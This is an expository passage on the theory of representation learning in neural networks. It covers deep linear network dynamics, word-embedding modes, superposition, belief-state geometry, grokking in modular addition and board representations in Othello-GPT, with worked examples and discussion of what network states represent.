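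Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the update rule used in training and can record every weight and gradient. Training is still hard to understand because an enormous number of weights affect one another. Researchers often simplify a network until its equations can be solved exactly, then check whether more realistic networks behave the same way.

### Four living things

The standard simplified case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but none of the nonlinear steps between them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved its training equations and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, then used such solutions to explain how knowledge of categories develops. Their network receives an item **x** and predicts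 its properties through two matrices of weights:

**h** = W₁**x**, predicted properties = W₂**h**.

Here is a version of their example, with 1 for each property that an item has:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
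| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Apart from a constant factor, this table is the matrix Σ of correlations between items and properties. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits it into separate modes:

Σ = s₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + s₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each **v** is a pattern over the items, each **u** is the pattern over properties that goes with it, and the singular value *s* measures how strong the association is. The table has four modes:

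| Mode | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all | +, +, +, + | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | +, +, −, − | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary or salmon | +, −, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0, 0, +, − | 1 |

If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small, the modes grow independently. We can then think of each mode as passing through one weight in the first layer, w₁, and one in the second, w₂. The product a = w₁w₂ measures how much of the mode the network has learned. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

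τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. When the two weights start equal, these combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀ and levels off at *s*:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Learning a mode takes a time of roughly (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so a mode with half the strength takes about twice as long. With a₀ = 0.001, the network in the example develops as follows:

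| Time (in units of τ) | Common to all | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | Prediction that a salmon flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

The network separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. As a result, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, although no training example pairs salmon with flying. Learning the mode common to all items adds 0.25 to this prediction, and learning the animal mode adds another 0.25, because half of the animals fly. Learning the canary-or-salmon mode later subtracts 0.5, which brings the prediction back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors with children's belief that worms have bones. A network with a single matrix of weights can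 compute the same final function, but it learns every mode at about the same speed and never makes errors of this kind.

### Strongest first

Saxe and colleagues also analysed data in which properties pass down a branching tree, as in evolution, with a small chance of changing along each branch. Broader divisions of the tree always have larger singular values, so the network learns them first. We can see why from the four items. Let each item have *d* properties, of which it shares *w* with its partner and *c* with each item of the other kind. Then

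s² = d + w − 2c for animal or plant, and s² = d − w for canary or salmon.

The broad distinction is stronger exactly when *w* is larger than *c*, that is, when a canary has more in common with a salmon than with an oak.

The theory predicts that networks learn strong distinctions first, so they learn coarse distinctions before fine ones only if the coarse ones are stronger. People learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", and Saxe and colleagues constructed similarity patterns in which intermediate categories like "bird" have the largest singular values.

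Some distinctions are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that K₁ out of N₁ items form a category, and that K₂ out of N₂ properties occur in its members with probability *p*, against a background rate of *q*. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂),

and show that the network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties reaches only 0.71 and disappears into the noise.

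This theory also helps with a problem about the origin of representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* objected that selection can fix a state's content only if something downstream already uses the state. In the equations above, w₁ produces the state and w₂ uses it, and each changes at a rate proportional to the other. If w₂ were exactly zero, w₁ would not change, but a tiny random value is enough, and from then on the state and its use strengthen each other. So at least in this very simple network, no organised use has to exist beforehand.

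The theory predicts how far apart the network's internal states are and when they separate, but it only partly determines what they represent. At time 2, the network hardly distinguishes the canary from the salmon, so its state for the canary can't yet stand for canaries in particular. But "animal" is our name for a mode that links two items with a set of properties, and "thing that moves" and "thing without roots" fit the table equally well. The theory also doesn't determine which neurons are involved, because any rotation of the hidden activations gives an equally good solution.

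### An artificial grammar

The prediction comes from linear networks, so it may not hold for transformers. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language to decide between two hypotheses about how people acquire language. The first is that learners begin with broad categories and restrict them later, and the second is that they begin with narrow patterns and generalise.

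Every sentence of the language contains one word from each of four 40-word categories, M, N, P and Q. N, P and Q divide into halves, and a word from the first half of N can precede only words from the first halves of P and Q. The halves of P and Q divide again, so each word in P can appear with only ten of the words in Q. A filler word at the start or end of each sentence stops the model from relying on absolute position.

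Wang and colleagues trained one model for 150,000 steps and saved it every 1,000. Plots of its embeddings showed P and Q as separate clusters by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. They then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the right category, half and quarter of Q. These models also learned the broad distinctions before the narrow ones, and the order stayed the same in six versions of the grammar that arranged the categories differently. In one test sentence, a model trained for 15,000 steps ranked all 40 words of Q above every other word, but in no sensible order within Q. It ranked some words that could never occur in that sentence above words that could, which is the same kind of error as the flying salmon.

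A rough calculation shows that the linear theory predicts this order. The word from M indicates only that a word from Q is due later, the word from N also indicates which half of Q it will come from, and the word from P indicates which quarter. So three earlier words support the broadest distinction, two the middle one and one the narrowest. For a linear network that predicts the Q word from these three, the strengths are in the ratio √3 : √2 : 1. The 1/s rule then predicts that the halves take about 1.2 times as long to learn as the whole categories, and the quarters 1.7 times as long, but in the plots they appear to take 2.9 and 5.6 times as long. Some discrepancy is to be expected, because these transformers are nonlinear and have only four numbers for each word's embedding. The study therefore supports the predicted order but not the formula for the learning times.

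The order of learning also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to a simplified next-token predictor trained on a squared loss. With one reweighting of that loss, the model learned all the modes at once. Coarse-to-fine learning therefore depends on both the data and the training method, and finding out whether it occurs in large language models requires checking records of their training.

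### Word vectors from counts

The table of living things listed their properties, but ordinary text has no such list. Word embeddings are a more realistic case that is still simple enough to solve. The 2013 algorithm word2vec gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have large dot products. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives the vectors that a close approximation of this training produces.

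Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The crucial quantity is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

If two words occur together exactly as often as chance would have it, M is 0. If they do so three times as often, M is 1, and if they never do, M is −2. Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial that is close to it when the vectors are small, and they weighted word pairs so that common ones like "of the" would not dominate. The loss then becomes, apart from constants,

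‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

where each row of W is the vector of one word. Training builds up the eigenvectors of M, which are its modes, from the strongest to the weakest. Each grows along an S-shaped curve until the vectors have no dimensions left. The derivation also assumes very small initial vectors and smooth gradient descent on the full data, but it assumes nothing about the language.

They tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. The approximate model solved 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Computing the best vectors directly from M, without training, gave 66.3%. An older approach, which uses the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ in place of M, scored 8.4%. It did poorly because the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never appear together, and fitting those pairs uses up the vectors'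 capacity. The strongest modes correspond to common topics on Wikipedia. The words nearest to the first three are mostly personal names, words about government and words about geography. By the hundredth mode, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

Karkada and colleagues found that the directions that solve analogies, like the one from "going" to "went", are mixtures of a few strong modes and many weak, noisy ones, rather than single modes. As training adds modes, each direction first becomes clearer and later gets noisier. A direction that a researcher can name may therefore not be something the network learned as a unit.

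Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why such directions should be parallel in the first place. Their model describes words by binary attributes that affect which words occur together. In a simplified version, each word has a value *r* of +1 or −1 for royalty and a value *g* of +1 or −1 for sex, and two words occur together more often when their values agree:

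log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) = J₁rᵢrⱼ + J₂gᵢgⱼ + constant.

Apart from the constant, the vectors (√J₁ r, √J₂ g) have exactly these dot products. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" then equals "queen", because the result has the royalty of "king" and the sex of "woman". The model also explains why an analogy survives when researchers delete all its word pairs from the corpus. "King" and "queen" still appear with many other words that have the same attributes.

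### How parallel the directions become

Concept directions in real networks are rarely perfectly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how close to parallel they become. Take a network that learns about red and blue squares and circles. We can measure the direction from circle to square among the red shapes and again among the blue ones. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, α, is 1 if they are parallel. What lowers it is an interaction mode, which groups red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles. Let ν be the strength of this mode divided by the strength of the shape mode, measured once in the inputs and once in the targets. At the end of training,

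α = (1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)).

With ratios of 0.25 and 0.16, α is about 0.67. α is 1 if either ratio is zero, as it is when the training labels give shape and colour separately.

A probe trained to detect squares among red shapes will work less well on blue ones as α falls. If its error rate would be 2% with parallel directions, it is about 9% at α = 0.67. The truth probes that failed on negated statements are a more extreme example. The α between affirmative and negated statements is −0.6 when the negation-dependent direction is twice as long as the general truth direction and at right angles to it.

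The exact result holds for two binary concepts, evenly balanced data and a linear network whose final layer is always optimal. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to some nonlinear networks and proved that two common nonlinear operations make concept directions less parallel. They report evidence of the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. In a convolutional network trained on images of coloured shapes, α also levelled off well below 1 and did not rise steadily. The theory predicts how well a probe will transfer between contexts, which is useful whichever account of content is correct, but it assumes that the two variables are shape and colour.

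### Months on a circle, cities on a map

Co-occurrence counts can also explain the maps and timelines that researchers have found in language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February are about as closely associated as November and December. If we write the months' values of M in a table, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the modes of any such table are waves. With the months numbered *m* from 1 to 12, their vectors have the form

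(a₁cos 30°m, a₁sin 30°m, a₂cos 60°m, a₂sin 60°m, …).

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle. The faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples to the circle. Years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve. Places have two coordinates, latitude and longitude, and the strongest modes vary slowly across the map. A few slow waves are enough to approximate both coordinates, which explains why a linear probe can recover them.

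Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of large language models. The agreement was close for months and years. For the American states, they calculated the modes numerically because the states do not lie on a regular grid, and the theory matched the general pattern. They proved the results only for word embeddings, and the theory does not account for context. In a language model, for instance, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is the month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords and of stars on the celestial sphere, and tentatively suggests that language models follow the same rule.

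When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of months with one another, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too, and the months' associations with such words are enough to reconstruct the calendar. Associations with number words, which aren't seasonal, were not enough. Their explanation is that the time of year is a hidden variable that affects a large part of the vocabulary, so its modes are far too strong to be disturbed by losing 144 entries from a huge table.

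This theory makes Williams's challenge of text-boundedness more precise. He suggested that a model's states might match the world only because they match the way people use words, and the theory derives that match from word counts alone. But the counts have this structure because people write about skiing in winter. The theory therefore describes one causal route from the seasons to the vectors, and someone who accepts that a model can get information about the world indirectly, through text, could take this as evidence that the vectors are about the time of year.

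The symmetry that explains the circle also limits how far its shape can determine what each point represents. We can map twelve evenly spaced points onto the months in 24 ways that preserve every distance, by rotating or reflecting the circle. The points correspond equally well to the hours on a clock face. We know which point represents January only because it is the vector for the word "January", so structural correspondence can fix the content of a single point only in combination with some other connection. A map of France has fewer symmetries, so its shape determines more of what its points represent.

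### Competition for space

A network has a limited number of dimensions. The linear theories predict that the strongest modes fill them one at a time until none are left, but a nonlinear network can use superposition to represent more properties than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models that show what determines which properties are represented. They gave each property an importance, a number that multiplies its reconstruction error in the loss, and varied how often the properties occurred.

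Take again two properties, each present with probability *p*, and a single number to store them in, but give them importances I₁ and I₂. If the network stores only the first, its best guess about the second is always *p*, which costs I₂p(1 − p) on average. If it stores both, with opposite signs, its errors cost (I₁ + I₂)p². Sharing is therefore better when

p < I₂ / (I₁ + 2I₂).

For two equally important properties, this means each must occur in less than a third of cases. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to about 8%. Above that threshold, the network gives the first property its own direction and doesn't represent the second. Likewise, as properties became rarer, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stopped dropping the less important ones and began fitting them into the same space as the others.

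In these experiments, the experimenters choose the contents by listing the properties that the network is trained to reconstruct. The result explains which of those properties will have vehicles and how the vehicles overlap. To apply it to a language model, we would need a list of the relevant properties and how much each one helps prediction, which nobody has.

Sparse autoencoders face a similar competition, which can distort what researchers find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that each entry of the autoencoder's dictionary serves one feature. If every feature is a simple on-off direction, a dictionary of *N* entries will find the *N* most frequent ones. If a feature is a circle, the autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more entries, each active on a smaller arc.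 In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up most of the other entries. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. If it does, the lack of an entry for a rare property would be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### What an ideal predictor has to track

Instead of starting from correlations in the data, we can start from the process that generates the data and ask what anyone would need to know to predict it. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it prints 0 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches otherwise. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the state, but can calculate how probable each state is. Starting from even odds, the probability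 of A for the next symbol develops like this:

| Symbols so far | Probability of state A |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0, 0 | 0.84 |
| 0, 1 | 0.43 |
| 1, 0 | 0.57 |

Each step uses Bayes's rule to account for the new symbol and then allows for a possible switch. The resulting probabilities are called a belief state. The term is technical and doesn't imply belief in the philosophical sense. The sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 contain the same symbols but lead to different belief states, so an ideal predictor has to distinguish them. It can treat two histories alike only if each possible future is as likely after one as after the other. It may therefore have to distinguish histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

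With two hidden states, all the belief states lie on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three, they lie in a triangle, and for some processes they form a fractal within it. We can calculate this shape before training any network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) did this for a process called Mess3 and trained a transformer on its output. The study found a linear projection of the final activations in the residual stream, the transformer's running list of numbers, onto a plane where they closely resembled the predicted fractal. Networks that represented this geometry better also had a lower loss.

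The prediction succeeded even though it was derived only from the data-generating process. It depends on the assumption that training brings the network close to an ideal predictor, and researchers can test it only on a process they know exactly, which rules out ordinary language. A linear projection is a probe, so by Harding's criteria the fractal shows that the activations carry the information. The link with lower loss suggests that the network uses this information, but an intervention would be stronger evidence.

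Belief-state theory comes closer to explaining content than the others, because it determines which differences between histories a good predictor must preserve. It also defines the correct probability of A after each history, so if the network's state after 0, 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.57, we can calculate how wrong it is. But what A is depends on facts outside the mathematics. The symbols might record whether a shop sold an umbrella each day, with A for dry weather and B for wet, or they might record a machine fault that follows the same probabilities. An ideal predictor would go through identical states in both cases. Even for a single source of data, several sets of hidden states can generate the same symbols with the same probabilities, and a predictor that learns only from the symbols has no basis for favouring one of them.

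## Small networks trained on tasks that are fully known

Much of the difficulty with the Paris direction is that nobody can list everything a direction in a language model might stand for, or give the correct value of each candidate for every text. Researchers can do both for a small network trained on an artificial task. If the task is to add two numbers, the candidates are the two numbers, their sum and functions of these, and anyone can calculate their values. There may be few enough inputs to try them all. Researchers can also analyse every part of the network and check how much of its behaviour their account fails to explain. The evidence about content is therefore stronger here than anywhere else, although it concerns very simple systems.

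### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

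The trained network adds by rotating points around circles. We can follow the method in a smaller case, 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. Divide a circle into seven steps of about 51.4° and place each number at its own step. The embedding stores a number's angle as a cosine and a sine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |

The attention and MLP layers then combine these values by the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

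cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, two steps round the circle. Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between this point and the point for *c*. On a second circle, each number sits at twice its original angle. Adding the scores from both circles separates the right answer more clearly from its neighbours:

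| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Second circle | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers, one circle would give the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, on which adding one to a number moves its point by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively. These step sizes are the network's key frequencies.

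Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights that turn the MLP's activations into output scores use almost nothing but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The predicted function of the sum explained 93–98% of the variance in activity along each direction. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they deleted only these ten, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

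We can therefore be unusually precise about what the states represent. The pairs 3 + 4, 5 + 2 and 100 + 20 all lead to nearly the same point on each circle, so after the MLP these directions represent the sum modulo 113, not the two numbers or their ordinary sum. A single direction is not enough to represent it, since the cosine is the same for sums of 10 and 103. Someone who labelled the cosine direction with frequency 14 by the inputs that activate it most would find sums of 0, 8, 105, 16 and 97. These sums are neighbours on the circle for that frequency, but the list would look like polysemanticity to someone who didn't know about the circle.

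### From memorising to adding

Networks trained on this task show a delay called grokking. They soon give the right answer for nearly all the training pairs, but only much later for pairs they weren't trained on. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. In the experiment on addition modulo 113, the improvement came after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

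Knowing the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back and look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five key frequencies, which shows how well the circles would do without help. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network would do without the circles. The measures divide training into three phases:

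| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses hardly change, but the excluded loss rises because the network's answers to the training pairs, which it had already memorised, depend increasingly on the circles. By the time the test loss drops, the circuit is essentially complete, and the only remaining change is the removal of the memorised answers that interfered with it.

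Weight decay seems to drive this process. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it favours solutions that reach a low loss with small weights, and the circles need smaller weights than a store of memorised answers. In these experiments, networks without weight decay or a similar restraint never made the transition, and with enough training data there was no delay. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between the two solutions and used this idea to predict two new effects, which they then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement is only partial. Successful predictions are better evidence for an explanation of training than a good fit to one run. If memorising does compete with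 the circuit, a network with less capacity to memorise should also skip the long delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests this prediction.

A complete record of training doesn't settle when the network started to represent the sum, because theories of representation disagree about which part of the record counts. The network's accuracy on new pairs suggests around epoch 10,000. The excluded loss suggests a date thousands of epochs earlier, when the circles were already helping to produce right answers, and Harding's criterion of use would favour that date. Shea's theory may favour the later one, because it requires the system to produce an outcome robustly, and the network failed on most new pairs until the cleanup phase.

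Nobody could have calculated the two measures during the run, because they depend on the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

### Why circles?

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent the task. The paper also objects that an earlier theoretical analysis assumes part of what needs explaining, because it begins by writing the weights as a sum of waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise treats how waves emerge from random weights and how the finished network uses them as separate questions.

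The mathematics of the months partly explains these circles. The rows of an addition table modulo 113 are also shifted copies of one another, so its modes are waves too, which makes circles a likely outcome. This doesn't explain why the network ended up with five circles, or with those particular five.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reproduced both grokking and the trigonometric mechanism in a model that generates images. Nguyen (2026) reports in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that Zhong and colleagues found networks in 2023 that add by a different procedure, which they called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" described above. Nguyen also reports that a 2025 account unifies all the known procedures under an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained in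 the usual way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with an alternative learning rule called DFC needed 9.3. So the training method can change which vehicles a network uses to represent the same sums.

Modular multiplication at first looked like an exception. A 2024 study reported that networks trained on it used all frequencies, with no simple pattern. Nguyen argues that the pattern is there but that researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

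| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, and the answer is 3. Multiplication therefore amounts to adding exponents, which a network can do on a clock whose numbers are in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The representation seemed complicated only because researchers described it in terms the network doesn't use.

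Knowing a network's mechanism doesn't always settle what its representations are about. If we leave out zero and relabel the numbers, the multiplication table modulo 113 becomes the addition table modulo 112. Since the network receives arbitrary tokens, the same trained network could be multiplying or adding. We know everything about how it works, but which operation it performs still depends on what the tokens mean to the people who use them.

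### A board inferred from moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board position in the game Othello, which never appears in the data. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves determines the whole position, but working out whether a square holds a black disc requires following every capture.

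Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it neither the rules nor the board. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the same network before training. To check whether it had just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

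They then trained probes to read off from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

As usual, random weights preserve some information, so probes on the untrained network do much better than guessing. Training the network made little difference to the linear probe but cut the non-linear probe's error rate to a fifteenth of what it was. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and learn the rules of Othello itself. The result for the untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training might only have made the list of moves easier to recover.

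Interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for one chosen square. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers could still draw on unedited information. If the edited position had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced these errors from an average of 2.68 per position to 0.12. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised responses to those positions, so its later layers must work out the legal moves from the state of the squares. The edits also let researchers cause misrepresentation deliberately. The activations then stand for a position different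 from the real one, and the network predicts moves that would be legal in that position.

Training affects how the network uses the board. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on about 140,000 games by human players, then measured how much each square contributed to each network's predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that make a move legal contributed most. In the one trained on human games, many other squares contributed too, as we might expect if it was predicting good moves.

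### Black or white, mine or yours

The failure of the linear probes was a puzzle, because later layers can easily read directions, and the network seemed to use the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved it by changing the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

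| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | yours |
| White disc | yours | mine |

A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached an accuracy of 99.6% on Othello-GPT, while a linear probe for colours never got above 75%. Colour is harder for a linear probe because it depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so recovering the colour takes a non-linear step. The truth probes had the same problem with negated statements.

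Because the players take turns, anyone who knows the number of moves played can translate one set of labels into the other. The choice between the two descriptions therefore depends on which distinction the network uses. A move is legal if it traps your discs between mine, and this rule is the same for both players. A rule stated in terms of colour would need separate versions for Black and White. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that, at every turn, drew only on the moves of the player about to move, and others that drew only on the opponent's. The network therefore seems to use the mine/yours distinction both to compute the board and to read it.

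Nanda and colleagues also made editing much simpler by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer instead of running repeated steps of gradient descent. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", for example, they pushed the activations along the "mine" direction for that square. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the older method. To remove a disc from the board, they pushed along the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors compared with 0.11. Adding the "mine" direction should also have different effects under the two descriptions. If it actually stood for "black", the network should treat the square as black whoever is to move, but if it stands for "mine", the network should treat the square as black on Black's turn and white on White's.

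Correcting the account of the content also changed the account of the vehicle. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way because they had probed for colour. Their probes found real information, and their edits changed the board that the network used, but they wrongly assumed that the network divides up the discs as a human spectator would. Nanda and colleagues warn that there may not always be a single right way to divide things up. They imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so we could call the neuron a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. Examining what the later layers compute from the neuron would help here as well, but if they used both quantities, there might be no reason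 to prefer either description.

### How much of Othello-GPT the board explains

If the network computes the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often breaks down from about halfway through a game. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so there may be shortcuts that need only part of the position. Yet when they edited the network's representation of the board late in a game, the predicted moves still changed as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network apparently has more than one way to find legal moves, and still uses its representation of the board when a shortcut would often be enough.

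*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adopts this two-step explanation and uses decision trees to describe what individual neurons compute. It also cites evidence that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can represent the board linearly, though less strongly than deeper ones.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They then used linear maps to align the activations of one model with those of another, and found similarities between 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. But two models could be similar because both encode the list of moves in a similar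 way. The models they aligned had also trained on only 20,000 games each. After that much training on random games, between 27% and 38% of their predicted moves were illegal, so what they shared can't have been an accurate and well-used board. The edits to Othello-GPT remain better evidence for an internal board.

These experiments establish that the network's states stand for the arrangement of the pieces, whatever the pieces are, and that they do so without anyone having labelled an arrangement during training. They don't show that the network represents wooden squares and plastic discs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical analysis that uses Othello as an example, describes the link between the token "F5" and a particular square as a convention that we add.

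### What a program does

The non-linear probes used on Othello-GPT might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this. Their programs were written in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid, and used five commands: turn left, turn right, move forward, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. Each training text gave five pairs of starting and resulting grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its result. The texts never showed the grids in between. After training on 500,000 of these texts, a transformer with 350 million parameters wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

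As the model wrote each command, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations and ran the partial program. They trained probes on the activations to predict which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. They called the probes' combined accuracy the semantic content of the activations. But the activations might only contain a list of the commands, and a probe could learn to work out the robot's path from that list.

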